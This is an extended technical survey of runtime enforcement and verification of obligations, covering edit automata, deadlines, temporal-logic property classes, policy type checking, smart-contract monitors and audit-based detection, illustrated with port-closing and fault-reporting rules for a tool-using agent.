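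Two edit automata that are each sound alone can break a rule when one is placed after the other. Suppose the first monitor ensures that port 1 is closed after it is opened, the second does the same for port 2, and the agent attempts o₁ o₂ c₁ (open port 1, open port 2, close port 1). The first monitor holds the actions until the agent attempts c₁, then releases all three together. The second monitor passes on o₁, which its rule doesn't cover, but holds o₂ until the agent attempts to close port 2, and holds c₁ because it comes after o₂. If the agent stops here, port 1 stays open, which violates the first monitor's rule.

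Inserted actions can cause conflicts too. In an example from *PoCo*, a language for combining policies whose monitors insert actions, one policy shows a pop-up warning before a download and another forbids pop-ups. In another example, a policy limits the number of open files, and its monitor can enforce the limit only if it counts the files that other policies open and close.

The monitor can handle overlapping payments if the order of independent actions doesn't matter. When c₁ arrives, it can release p₁ and c₁ and keep p₂ in the buffer. When c₂ arrives, it releases p₂ and c₂. The output is p₁ c₁ p₂ c₂ p₃ c₃ ..., nothing is pending after any release, and every payment is eventually released. Because this output differs from what the agent attempted, it fails the strict form of transparency, but it satisfies the weaker form on any system where payments to different suppliers are independent.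 Ligatti and colleagues found no simple description of the rules that edit automata can enforce in the weaker sense, and their theorem for that case essentially restates how the automata work.

### When the agent needs an answer

The pay and confirm example assumes that the agent carries on while the monitor holds its payment. Ligatti and colleagues call this feigned acceptance, in which the target proceeds as if its actions had taken effect. This works if the target doesn't need anything back. But a payment usually returns a receipt number, which the confirmation may have to include. If so, the agent can't confirm until it has the number, and the monitor can't get the number until it releases the payment, which it is holding until the agent confirms.

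The port rule fails in the same way. If the monitor holds *open* until *close* arrives, it also has to hold the *test* in between. The agent opened the port to run that test and may have nothing to do until it gets the result.

Ligatti and colleagues had pointed this out in 2003, writing that precise enforcement is often the right standard when a delay would change what the program does, as it usually would in interactive programs that wait for a return value. By their theorem, a monitor for such a program can enforce only safety properties unless something else restricts the program's behaviour. AI agents that call tools mostly work like this, because the language model reads the result of one call before it chooses the next.

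*A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) addressed the problem with a new model, the mandatory results automaton, which sits between the target and the system that executes the target's actions. When the target attempts an action, the automaton may have the system execute it, execute other actions first, or execute nothing, but it must return a result to the target before it receives the target's next action. It can also alter results, for instance by removing secret files from a directory listing, which an edit automaton can't express.

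In this model, a monitor that holds a payment still has to give the agent a result, so it has to make one up. A made-up result may be good enough for an action whose only result is "done", but an invented receipt number is useless to the supplier. Transactions avoid this problem because a database can execute the trigger provisionally, return the real value and still undo everything later. This matters for obligations in particular because some duties need a value from their trigger, which is one of the two cases where Ribeiro and Ferreira found that a provision can't replace an obligation.

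### Actions that can't wait

A monitor can't hold some actions, even if the agent needs no immediate answer. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A monitor can't hold an email until it sees whether the program misuses the reply, because the reply comes from a system outside the monitor's control, which responds only after it receives the email. Other actions change their meaning when they are delayed. For example, an order to buy shares at the current price is a different order an hour later.

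Some actions can't be inserted by a monitor, for instance because they require a secret key that it doesn't have. This restricts monitors that perform a duty themselves more than monitors that hold and release actions, since those only replay what the agent has supplied. A simple monitor can't insert a fault report either, but it could hold back the agent's other actions until the agent has reported the fault.

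Ligatti and colleagues proposed handling these limits by listing, for each system, the actions the monitor can't suppress and those it can't insert. They hoped to build on their earlier automata that could only suppress or only insert actions.

Another problem is that the construction has no upper limit on how long an action waits or how many actions the monitor stores. In the overlapping example, both grow forever. Even in the simple version of the rule, a payment may wait a month for its confirmation, by which time the part may have sold out. The theorem is still correct because it only says that a compliant trace gets through eventually, which sets no deadline for the monitor, just as the rule sets none for the agent. The monitor of Ribeiro and colleagues avoids this problem because the duty must come before the transaction ends. Talhi and colleagues later studied monitors with limited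 memory, which can enforce fewer rules.

### What happens to a violating trace

Soundness and transparency specify exactly what must happen to a compliant trace, but they require only that the monitor turn a violating trace into some compliant one, which can be the empty trace. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found how much this leaves open when they studied a worked example from *Edit Automata*. The example is a market in which anyone who takes some apples must pay for them, with a diagram of an automaton for the rule. Bielova and Massacci tried to use the theorem from the same work to show that this automaton enforces the rule, and they failed.

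The reason is that the proof of the theorem builds a different automaton. The one in the diagram issues a warning if someone takes apples and doesn't pay immediately, while the one in the proof only holds actions and releases them, as in the pay and confirm example. Bielova and Massacci ran both on the same input and got the results below. The number after each action is the number of apples.

| Customer attempts | Output of the automaton in the diagram | Output of the automaton in the proof |
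|---|---|---|
| *pay 1, take 1* | *take 1, pay 1* | *pay 1, take 1* |
| *take 1, pay 2, take 2* | *warn* | nothing |
| *take 1, browse, pay 2, take 2* | *warn, take 2, pay 2* | nothing |

The two automata produce equivalent outputs on compliant input, because the order of taking and paying doesn't matter in this market, but quite different outputs on violating input. In the last row, a customer takes one apple without paying, looks around and then buys two more. The automaton in the diagram warns the customer and allows the second purchase. Because of the unpaid apple, the automaton in the proof blocks the second purchase and everything the customer does after it.

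Even the diagram doesn't quite match the description in words. Bielova and Massacci read the text as requiring the output *warn, browse, pay 2, take 2* in the last row, since browsing is allowed, but the automaton omits *browse*. They also found cases that the text doesn't settle, such as a customer who pays for one apple, browses, and then pays for two and takes two. They concluded that the claim of effective enforcement applies the definition too loosely, because the rule was stated only in English, without specifying which traces comply.

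Bielova and Massacci responded by classifying edit automata by what they output as well as by which rules they enforce. Late automata always output some prefix of the input. All-or-nothing automata are late automata that at each step release either everything they hold or nothing. The automata from the proof are all-or-nothing automata that release only compliant prefixes, and Bielova and Massacci named them Ligatti automata. They also showed how to build a Ligatti automaton directly from a rule written as an automaton.

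The criticism doesn't refute any of the theorems, but it affects how useful they are for obligations, where the violating traces matter most. When an agent pays and doesn't confirm, a monitor might cancel the payment, send the confirmation itself, or let the payment stand and warn someone. The first two both enforce the rule. Whoever writes the rule has to choose between them, and G(pay → F confirm) doesn't record the choice. The third isn't enforcement, because it leaves the payment unconfirmed, but a company that urgently needs the part may prefer it.

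### Smart contracts that wait for later transactions

The objections about results and unlimited delay are both weaker on a platform that can execute an action, return its result and still undo it for a limited time. Some blockchains can now do this. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on the ledger that can hold and send money.

Smart contracts already enforce one obligation much as Ribeiro and colleagues proposed. In a flash loan, a contract lends money without collateral, on the condition that the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The borrower can use the money in the meantime, for example to buy an asset in one market and sell it for more in another. If the borrower has not repaid the loan by the end, the transaction fails, and the ledger looks as if the loan had never taken place.

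*Monitoring the Future of Smart Contracts* (Capretto, Ceresa and Sánchez, 2024) extended this to duties that fall in a later transaction. Normally, a transaction's effects are permanent once it commits, so a monitor has to decide before any later transaction arrives. Future monitors can leave a transaction undecided for a fixed number of later transactions. If the required action occurs within this window, the earlier transaction commits; otherwise, it aborts. A contract could then offer a flash loan that the borrower takes out in one transaction and repays in another.

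The idea relies on optimistic rollups, which execute transactions outside the main blockchain to save cost and then post the results to it. They are called optimistic because the blockchain doesn't check the results when it receives them. Anyone can challenge a wrong result during a set period, often about a week, and the effects become final only when this period ends. Since the platform already has to delay finality, a monitor can use the same delay to wait for a duty to be performed.

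The fixed window also guarantees that every transaction is decided after a known number of later ones, whereas an edit automaton might hold it forever. But the window makes the rule stricter, changing "repay eventually" to "repay within the window", so a borrower who repays one transaction too late breaks it. The platform can also undo only what happens on its own ledger. If a merchant ships goods before a payment is decided and the payment then aborts, the platform can't recall the goods.

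## Which obligations are liveness, and what a deadline changes (2001 to 2012)

The window in a future monitor works as a deadline, and people who write obligations by hand often set a deadline from the start. A library lends a book for three weeks, and a data protection rule may let a company keep a record for 30 days. These rules aren't liveness properties, because no finite prefix can break a liveness property, and a reader who still has the book in the fourth week has broken the library's rule for good. The common short explanation that monitors can't enforce obligations because obligations are liveness properties therefore doesn't apply to these rules.

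### A policy language without liveness

Hilty and colleagues designed their 2005 policy language so that nobody can write a liveness property in it. They reasoned that people who demand an action generally set a time limit for it. In temporal logic, "eventually φ" means the same as "φ does not stay false forever", or ¬G¬φ. The language allows no temporal operator inside a negation, so it cannot express "eventually" this way. Its "until" is also weak, so "protect the data until the owner declassifies it" holds even if the owner never does, as long as the protection lasts forever.

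They sorted the obligations that remain by whether they cover a limited period and by whether the monitor can observe compliance.

| | The monitor can observe it | The monitor can't observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited period | Pay a fee within a fixed number of days | Delete the data within a fixed number of days |
| Unlimited period | Request a fresh copy of the data at least every 30 days | Do not distribute the data further |

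All four examples are safety properties if the clock keeps running. A fee still unpaid the day after the limit makes a bad prefix, and so does a month without a request. But Hilty and colleagues found that a monitor can enforce only some of the observable obligations by refusing actions. In their example, the monitor enforces a ban on future access to a certain record by refusing access requests. When somebody doesn't pay, the monitor has no request to refuse, so it can only wait for the period to end and then impose a penalty. If it can't observe the duty, it first needs evidence, for example from an audit.

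The wording of a rule is a poor guide to whether a blocking monitor can enforce it. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) gives "data d must not be stored for more than 30 days" as an example of an obligation. The rule is worded as a prohibition, but the recipient has to delete the data in time to comply.

Hilty and colleagues collected their requirements from privacy policy languages, research papers and the data protection laws of several countries. They claimed only that liveness doesn't seem to matter for privacy requirements, and didn't count how many of the rules had time limits. Rules for software tools look different. *Obligations and Their Interaction with Programs*, by Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2007), opens with four examples, three of which have no time limit. A developer who checks a file out of a shared code repository must eventually check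 it back in, a programmer must eventually close each bug report assigned to her, and a customer must pay for what he bought, in instalments if necessary.

### Duties that a finite trace can settle

Dougherty and colleagues treat each obligation as a separate object, which comes into being at one point in a run and has its own set of compliant continuations. An obligation is violated at the first point from which no possible run complies. It is discharged at the first point from which every possible run complies. Every violation has such a point exactly when the set is a safety property. Every fulfilment has such a point exactly when the set is a guarantee property:

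∀σ: σ ∈ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σ[..i]β ∈ P

If a trace satisfies a guarantee property P, it has a finite prefix whose every continuation also satisfies P. Replacing "satisfies" with "violates" gives the definition of safety, so the negation of a safety property is always a guarantee property.

By this division, obligations that forbid an action are safety properties, obligations that require an action eventually are guarantee properties, and obligations with a deadline are both. The table below applies these definitions to six duties, assuming that the clock never stops. W is the weak "until", so ¬access W log means "no access until there has been a log entry". F≤30 means "within 30 minutes". The last column assumes that the monitor has already allowed the trigger.

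| Duty | Formula | Safety | Guarantee | Liveness | Can a blocking monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the port eventually | F close | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Close the port within 30 minutes | F≤30 close | Yes | Yes | No | No, because it can't stop the clock |
| Log before the next access | ¬access W log | Yes | No | No | Yes, by refusing the access |
| Never redistribute the data | G ¬share | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it sees every transfer |
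| Delete the data eventually and never redistribute it | F delete ∧ G ¬share | No | No | No | Only the ban on redistribution |
| Close the port after every opening | G(open → F close) | No | No | Yes | No |

Only two of the six duties are liveness properties. One, "close the port eventually", is a guarantee property because after a single opening, one *close* discharges the duty permanently. Under the other, the standing rule in the last row, the agent may reopen the port after closing it, so no prefix is enough to determine whether the whole trace complies. Dougherty and colleagues mostly avoid this complication by creating a new obligation for each opening and judging each one separately.

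Dougherty and colleagues make one slip in their classification when they name "until" conditions as the standard example of duties that are neither safety nor guarantee properties. A strong "until" duty, such as "keep the port open until the test has finished, and the test must finish", is a guarantee property, because once the test has finished with the port still open, nothing later can undo that. Spot's *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, the manual page of a software library that classifies such formulas, uses "a until b" as an example of a guarantee property. Dougherty and colleagues may have meant that the condition is neither safety nor liveness, which is correct. The fifth row, which combines a demand with a ban, is a better example of a duty that is neither safety nor guarantee.

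### The other meaning of "obligation"

Temporal logic has a class of properties also called "obligation", but the port rule doesn't belong to it. The name comes from Manna and Pnueli's *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990), which classifies properties of infinite traces by how many of a trace's prefixes must belong to a chosen set of good prefixes.

| Class | Which prefixes must be good | Example |
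|---|---|---|
| Safety | All | The port never opens |
| Guarantee | At least one | The port closes at some time |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many | The port closes again and again, forever |
| Persistence | All from some point on | The port eventually stays closed for good |

An obligation, for Manna and Pnueli, is any combination of safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not". They chose the word because the simplest combinations express a conditional demand. "Either the agent never opens the port, or it closes the port at some time" can also be read as "if the agent ever opens the port, it must close it at some time":

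G ¬open ∨ F close

This is weaker than the port rule. The trace *close, open, tick, tick, ...* satisfies it even though the *close* comes before the *open*. A single *close* is also enough for a thousand openings. The port rule, G(open → F close), requires a later *close* for each opening, which makes it a recurrence property that no such combination of safety and guarantee properties can express.

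Manna and Pnueli's example of a recurrence property outside the obligation class is the set of infinite sequences of *a* and *b* in which *b* occurs infinitely often. If *a* means *open*, *b* means *close*, and the agent does nothing else, this is the port rule, because every *open* in such a sequence has a later *close* exactly when the sequence contains infinitely many *close* actions.

Conversely, every safety property is an obligation in the temporal-logic sense, including a plain ban on reading the payroll database, even when no earlier access triggered the ban. Dougherty and colleagues pointed out this clash in terminology in a parenthesis. Five years later, in *The Specification and Compilation of Obligation Policies for Program Monitoring*, Xu and Fong (2012) credited them with the finding that the obligations relevant to software security are safety properties, guarantee properties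 and their Boolean combinations. This is a fair summary of their examples if it is about single duties, but it is too narrow for standing rules because it leaves out the port rule. The names of the other classes have changed too. Manna and Pnueli apologised to their readers for changing them so often, and Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, uses "response" where the earlier work has "recurrence".

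Whether a property is a liveness property is a separate question from its place in this hierarchy. "Close the port eventually" is a guarantee and the port rule is a recurrence, and both are liveness properties.

Recurrence properties resemble the renewal properties of Ligatti and colleagues, except that their good prefixes can be any set, while those of a renewal property must be the ones that comply with the rule themselves. This explains why, for two ports with overlapping openings, the rule for each port is a renewal property but the conjunction of the two rules is not. Manna and Pnueli proved that the conjunction of two recurrence properties is always a recurrence property. For the ports, a prefix can count as good if port 2 has just become closed for the first time since port 1 was last closed. A compliant trace has infinitely many such prefixes even if the two ports are never closed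 at the same moment. But port 1 may be open again by then, so the monitor still can't release what it holds.

How common each class is depends on who writes the rules. Spot's manual includes a count for a well-known 1998 collection of 55 software specification patterns.

| Most precise class | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Safety | 37 |
| Recurrence | 12 |
| Obligation (in the temporal-logic sense) | 2 |
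| Reactivity (combinations of recurrence and persistence) | 2 |
| Guarantee | 1 |
| Persistence | 1 |

A single duty with a deadline is both a safety and a guarantee property, but none of the 55 patterns is both. The collection covers software specifications in general, so it is weak evidence of how often access rules have deadlines. Most of its patterns are safety properties, even though the logic they are written in was built to express liveness.

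### Approximating a duty from both sides

If a duty is not a safety property, a monitor can still watch for any violations that show up in a finite prefix. Dougherty and colleagues proposed monitoring two approximations of a duty P. The safety closure is the safety part of P in Alpern and Schneider's decomposition, and a trace outside it has certainly violated P. The interior is the largest guarantee property contained in P, and a trace inside it has certainly fulfilled P. Both can be computed from a Büchi automaton for P, using the construction that Alpern and Schneider published in 1987.

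How much this helps varies a good deal.

| Duty | Violations the monitor can detect | Fulfilments the monitor can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Close the port eventually, after one opening | None | All |
| Delete the data eventually and never redistribute it | Redistribution only | None |
| Close the port after every opening | None | None |

The last duty, the port rule, has no bad prefixes, so its safety closure contains every trace. Its interior is empty, because any prefix can be followed by an *open* with no *close* after it. The monitor can therefore never reach a verdict on the rule as a whole. It can only report whether a port is currently open.

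Dougherty and colleagues define both approximations relative to the runs that a given system can produce, so knowledge of the system can improve them. Suppose the company's platform ends every agent session after an hour, and nobody can act in a session once it has ended. If a session ends with the port open, no possible continuation on this platform contains the missing *close*. The port rule is therefore a safety property relative to this platform, and a monitor can detect a violation when the session ends. A blocking monitor still can't stop the session from ending, so it detects the violation too late to prevent it.

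They also proved a result about time limits for systems that have only finitely many possible next steps at each point and put no other restriction on their runs. If a duty in such a system is both a safety property (every violation shows up in finite time) and a guarantee property (every fulfilment does too), then there is a fixed number of steps within which every run either discharges or violates it. The duty therefore has a deadline, even if no one wrote one down.

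### From "eventually" to "within n steps"

To turn the port rule into a deadline rule, replace F with F≤n:

G(open → F≤n close)

Hilty and colleagues define F≤n with the operator X, where X φ means that φ is true one time step later. For n = 3,

F≤3 close = close ∨ X close ∨ XX close ∨ XXX close

A rule that the agent must close the port within three steps means that it closes the port in the current step or in one of the next three. A deadline of n steps can therefore be written as n + 1 alternatives joined by "or", while "eventually" would need infinitely many. A monitor can check the deadline's alternatives one at a time, and the rule is broken when the last one has failed.

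Suppose each clock tick starts a new time step, and the agent opens the port in step 0 and then hangs.

| Time step | Trace so far | Steps left in which to close the port |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *open* | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| 1 | *open, tick* | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | *open, tick, tick* | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | *open, tick, tick, tick* | 3 |
| 4 | *open, tick, tick, tick, tick* | None: this is the first bad prefix |

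Under the original rule, the table would have no such row, however long it was. Hilty and colleagues date the violation the same way for a rule that requires a message within three steps of an authorisation. If the message doesn't come in steps 0 to 3, the violation occurs at step 4. An implementation has to specify that the trigger is step 0, because a monitor that counted it as step 1 would report a breach one step too early.

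The table holds only if the clock keeps ticking. If finite traces count as complete runs, a run may end after *open, tick*, which violates the rule but isn't a bad prefix, so "close within three steps" is not a safety property by the strict definition. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, had already noticed that the usual split between safety and liveness doesn't fit rules about real time, and defined both relative to a condition such as the progress of time. If we consider only traces in which time goes on forever, as it does outside the model, every trace that misses a deadline has a bad prefix.

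The same conversion works for the fault rule, G(fault → F report). Engineers use rules of this form often enough to have a standard pattern for them. In an example from the University of Kaiserslautern's *Bounded Response*, a machine that assumes a malfunction must inform the user within 11 time units. We can also chain such rules. If the agent must report a fault within 10 minutes and an engineer must respond to each report within 20, every fault gets a response within 30 minutes. Without the deadlines, we could only conclude that a response comes eventually.

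Lateness now counts as a violation, as it does with a future monitor's window. An agent that closes the port in step 4 breaks the new rule, although it complied with the old one. A larger n doesn't remove the problem, because for every n some agent closes the port one step too late.

The original rule does not determine n, so whoever writes the deadline rule must choose it on other grounds. A limit of 30 minutes makes the server agent break off a test that takes 40, and a limit of a day leaves the port exposed for most of that day. Choosing sensibly requires knowing roughly how long the tests take and how much risk each extra minute adds. Under the fault rule, an agent that must report within 10 minutes may also have to write the report before it understands the fault. The numbers in the research literature don't help with this choice. The 90 days that Hilty and colleagues allow for deleting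 a record in one example and the 11 time units of the malfunction pattern are only illustrations.

A bare deadline rule also fails to distinguish late compliance from none. Once the agent has missed the deadline at step 3, the trace violates the rule whether the agent closes the port in step 5 or leaves it open for a year. A company that wants the port closed even when the agent is late needs a second rule for that case. Lawyers call such a duty a "secondary" obligation, which may compensate for another that somebody failed to meet. It is one of the 30 kinds of obligation in *Black's Law Dictionary* against which Dougherty and colleagues tested their model.

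### A type checker for obligations

Xu and Fong argued that people long ago found ways to make obligations enforceable by attaching deadlines, rewards and penalties to them. They wanted to give people who write computer policies the same tools. Ribeiro and colleagues' transactions work only where the system can undo actions. Xu and Fong instead change the rule so that a monitor can enforce it without undoing anything.

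Their policy language divides an obligation into four parts, of which only the duty itself is compulsory:

- the trigger, which brings the duty into force
- the duty, an action that the program must take or avoid
- the time window in which it applies
- the penalty for violating it, or the reward for fulfilling it

A typical rule has the form "whenever the trigger occurs, if the duty is fulfilled within k steps, apply the reward from then on; otherwise, apply the penalty after k steps". Penalties and rewards are themselves rules about what the program may do from that point, and a reward can simply impose no restrictions.

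A type checker examines each rule before it is used. It works upward from the smallest parts of the formula and gives each part one of two types. An "enforceable" part is a safety property that the empty trace satisfies, so a monitor can prevent every violation by refusing an action. A "monitorable" part is a guarantee property that the empty trace doesn't satisfy, so a monitor can detect when the program has fulfilled it. Each type also has a bound, the number of steps after which the monitor can stop watching, or infinity if there isn't one. The complete rule must have the type "enforceable". If it doesn't, the checker identifies the part that caused the failure.

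Xu and Fong show how this works with a library that wants its books back. One step in the trace stands for one day.

| Draft of the rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Return every book you borrow | Rejected | A monitor can detect a return but can't detect that a return will never come |
| Return every book you borrow, or lose the right to borrow | Rejected | There is no day on which the penalty would start |
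| Return every book you borrow within 30 days, or lose the right to borrow | Accepted | On day 30 the monitor knows whether to start refusing loans |

The middle draft shows why a penalty alone isn't enough. The reader can always answer that he still intends to bring the book back.

A deadline alone doesn't make an obligation enforceable either, though the library example doesn't show this. Xu and Fong count finite traces as complete runs, so in their model "return the book within 30 days" is monitorable but not enforceable. A rule with only a trigger and this duty would fail the type check. The third draft passes because it has both a deadline and a penalty, and the penalty consists of refusals. If the book is late, the monitor only has to refuse a loan when the reader next asks for one. A blocking monitor still can't make sure the book comes back in time, because it can't stop day 31 from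 arriving.

Some familiar penalties don't fit this scheme. In their introduction, Xu and Fong call "return the book in three weeks or pay a dollar a day" perfectly enforceable, but a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot collect a dollar. It could refuse further loans until the reader pays, but paying the fine would then be another duty, with refused loans as the penalty for not paying.

### The compiler

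Once a rule has passed the check, a compiler turns it into a monitor. The monitor's state is a set of conditions and trigger rules. A condition specifies which actions are currently allowed, and the monitor refuses any action that fails a condition in the set. A trigger rule specifies which entries to add to the set or delete from it when a given action occurs.

The simplest useful case is the rule for checking files in and out. According to Xu and Fong's explanation, a developer who has checked out a file may not check out another until the first is back. Three entries are enough:

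- A: when somebody checks out a file, add B and C
- B: refuse every check-out
- C: when somebody checks a file in, delete B and C

| Entries in force | Action attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Check out | Allowed; B and C come into force |
| A, B, C | Check out | Refused because of B |
| A, B, C | Edit the file | Allowed |
| A, B, C | Check in | Allowed; B and C are deleted |
| A | Check out | Allowed again |

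The compiler builds larger monitors out of smaller ones. For "enforce this rule before that event", it runs a monitor for the rule alongside a monitor that waits for the event and then deletes the first monitor's entries. For "eventually", it would in principle have to start a new monitor at every step, in case the pattern begins there. If the pattern takes at most k steps, k + 1 copies are enough, because the compiler can restart the oldest copy at each step.

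Xu and Fong proved that a monitor compiled from an enforceable rule allows exactly the traces that satisfy the rule, so it is both sound and transparent in the earlier terms. They don't know whether the checker rejects some rules that a monitor could enforce. The checker and compiler together took 1,347 lines of Java. Xu and Fong left testing them on real programs, such as Android applications, to future work.

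### Making the next action depend on the duty

The check-out monitor has the same structure as the two-state automaton for the tightened port rule, and both enforce a safety property weaker than the duty people care about. Dougherty and colleagues stated the original duty as "eventually check the file back in". A developer who checks out one file, keeps it forever and never asks for another breaks no rule that the monitor enforces.

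Xu and Fong's printed formula for this example includes the original duty, requiring both that the developer eventually check the file in and that nobody check out a file in the meantime. But their type checker would reject the formula, because the first half is monitorable but not enforceable. Only the second half matches the explanation in their text and can become a monitor.

Such a rule turns the duty into a provision for a later action. "After opening a port, close it" becomes "before opening another port, have closed the last one". The monitor can check this when the agent next tries to open a port, and refuse if the last one is still open. The agent still decides whether to perform the duty, and its reason for doing so is to get the action the monitor is withholding. An agent that has hung makes no further attempts, so it leaves the port open. Pretschner and colleagues write of the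 similar case of penalties that the monitor enforces the penalty and not the obligation itself.

The method works best when the program needs the withheld action often and soon. Under one rule that Xu and Fong take from Dougherty and colleagues, once a user has tried to open a document without permission, every later attempt by that user to open a document must be logged. A blocking monitor can't avoid this duty by refusing the first attempt, because the duty applies even if the attempt is refused. But it can refuse each later access until there is a new log entry, so the user can't read documents without one. If the user stops trying to open documents, there is nothing to log.

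For the server agent's fault rule, the monitor could block all other work until the agent sends a report. An agent with a queue of tasks would then send one promptly, but the report might not be useful, because the monitor checks only that a message of the right kind was sent.

How long the refusal lasts affects readers' incentive to return books. Under the library rule that passed the check, a reader who misses the 30-day deadline can never borrow again, even if he brings the book back on day 31, so the rule gives him no further reason to return it. A penalty of "no loans until the book is back" would give him a reason. It also passes the type checker, since it bans check-outs only until an event the monitor can detect. But a reader who doesn't plan to borrow anything for a year could keep the book for that year without being affected by the ban.

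It also matters whom the monitor refuses. If "every check-out" in the file rule means check-outs by the same developer, the refusal puts pressure on the person who has the file. If it covers the whole team, a developer who goes on holiday with a file checked out loses nothing, while her colleagues can't work. The formula is the same in both cases. They differ only in which actions count as a check-out, and the type checker doesn't examine that.

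## Detecting a broken obligation afterwards (2005 to 2015)

A monitor that can't make an agent close a port may still detect that the agent has failed to close it. Someone can then close the port, question whoever runs the agent, or impose a penalty. But a detector observes only a prefix of the agent's execution, and for many duties no prefix is enough to decide whether the agent has complied.

### Three verdicts

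Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave monitors three possible verdicts on a rule. LTL is the temporal logic used so far, and TLTL is a version with real time. After a prefix u, the verdict on a rule φ is

- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

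The definition assumes that the run never ends and only the observation stops, so an agent that hangs produces an endless series of ticks. A verdict of true or false is final because no later event can change it.

The table applies the definition to an agent that opens a port, with one tick per minute.

| Rule | After *open* | After *open, close* | After *open* and 31 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| F close | Inconclusive | True | Inconclusive |
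| G(open → F close) | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| F≤30 close | Inconclusive | True | False |
| G(open → F≤30 close) | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | False |

As before, a monitor can confirm F close but never refute it. It can do neither for the port rule, because every prefix has both a compliant and a violating continuation. Detection therefore needs the deadline as much as prevention does. With a deadline, the monitor reaches a verdict on each opening at tick 31, or earlier if the agent closes the port.

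Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, found a simple test for formulas of this kind. It uses the strong "until" operator U, where "true U φ" is another way of writing F φ. For each "until" without a time limit, count the negations around it. If the count is even for all of them, some monitor detects every fulfilment of the rule. If it is odd for all of them, some monitor detects every violation. Written with only "until", "and" and "not", the port rule becomes

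¬(true U (open ∧ ¬(true U close)))

The outer "until" has one negation around it and the inner one has two, so the port rule passes neither half of the test. If the inner "until" gets a time limit, the test counts only the outer one, which has a single negation, so a monitor can detect every violation. Passing the test guarantees that a monitor exists, but failing it doesn't prove that none does. The argument from the two continuations proves that the port rule has none.

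An inconclusive verdict is of little use to an engineer who wants to know whether anything needs attention. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes splitting it into "presumably true" and "presumably false". We can read each as the verdict the rule would get if the run stopped now. The port rule is then presumably false while a port is open and presumably true once the agent has closed it. These verdicts can change with every action, unlike final ones, so they can justify a reminder but hardly a penalty.

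### Monitorable rules with undetectable violations

Researchers call a rule monitorable if it is worth watching for a verdict, but they disagree about what that requires. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) compared the main definitions and checked their proofs by computer.

The weakest definition of monitorability, often attributed to a 2006 paper by Pnueli and Zaks, requires only that at least one prefix lead to a final verdict. The rule "either the second action is an approval, or the port closes again and again forever" therefore counts as monitorable, because the verdict is true if the second action is an approval. If the second action is anything else, the monitor will never reach a verdict.

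Bauer and colleagues excluded such cases by calling a rule monitorable only if a final verdict remains possible after every prefix. They call a prefix "ugly" if no verdict can follow it. Every safety property and every guarantee property is monitorable in this sense, but the port rule is not, because all of its prefixes are ugly.

Even this definition doesn't ensure that a monitor detects violations. F close meets it because a *close* at any time would let the monitor report that the property is satisfied. But if an agent never closes the port, the verdict stays inconclusive forever, so the monitor never detects a violation of this obligation.

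The strongest definition that Amjad and colleagues consider requires a final verdict on every infinite trace. They show that a rule meets this definition exactly when it is both a safety and a guarantee property. A single duty with a deadline meets it if the clock keeps running. The standing rule G(open → F≤30 close) doesn't, because a monitor can never confirm that an agent will close every port it opens in future. The monitor can still detect every violation, which is enough for this purpose.

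### When the monitor can't see the duty

So far the monitor has been able to detect whether the agent closes the port. Suppose instead that the server agent sends a log file to an outside contractor, who must delete it within 90 days. The company's monitor can't detect whether the contractor deletes the file, because the deletion happens on the contractor's machine.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, analyses what an observer can infer about events it doesn't see. He calls a system diagnosable if, whenever a hidden error occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has occurred. Three of his examples differ only in what follows the error:

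- A visible signal always appears two steps later. The observer learns of every error after a fixed delay.
- Nothing visible changes. The observer never learns of the error.
- A visible signal always appears, but possibly after a very long time. The observer learns of every error eventually, but there is no fixed time after which silence means that all is well.

A contractor who keeps a file is usually in the second situation. A missed deadline leaves nothing for the company to see, so the company has to arrange for it to have some visible consequence in order to detect it.

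Hilty and colleagues proposed three ways to do this in 2005. The company can reserve the right to demand evidence, for example through an audit. It can require the contractor to deliver evidence without being asked, such as a signed report from a trusted third party. Or it can release the file only into an environment that restricts what the contractor can do with it, as digital rights management does for films and music. Each method substitutes something the monitor can observe for something it can't, and relies on another party or system being trustworthy.

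| Substitute | What the monitor sees | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Audit on demand | The auditor's finding | The auditor can find every copy, is honest and answers in time |
| Signed report | Whether the report arrives by its due date | Whoever signs the report has checked and is telling the truth |
| Restricted environment | That the file went only into that environment | Nobody can tamper with the environment or copy what it displays |

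Only the third method tries to prevent violations. Hilty and colleagues doubted it would work well for personal data, since people can re-record anything that leaves the environment, but they thought it could at least prevent careless mistakes.

They illustrated the audit method with an example of two government agencies. Agency A gives agency B a citizen's record, which B must delete within 90 days. A can't observe the deletion, so it settles for the weaker goal of penalising B within another 30 days if B doesn't delete the record in time. The procedure has three steps.

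1. Before A releases the record, B signs a statement accepting the audit and the penalty. This is a provision, which A can check on the spot.
2. On day 90, A decides whether to investigate. If it does, it sends a request to an independent auditor.
3. The auditor replies on day 91. If the reply reports a violation, A applies the penalty the next day.

Hilty and colleagues state that the weaker goal follows logically from these steps if two conditions hold. The auditor must always answer within a day and be able to tell whether B has deleted the record, and A must investigate whenever B hasn't. An agency that audits only a random sample fails the second condition. The procedure then relies on deterrence, which depends on the people involved. Hilty and colleagues left deterrence out of their analysis.

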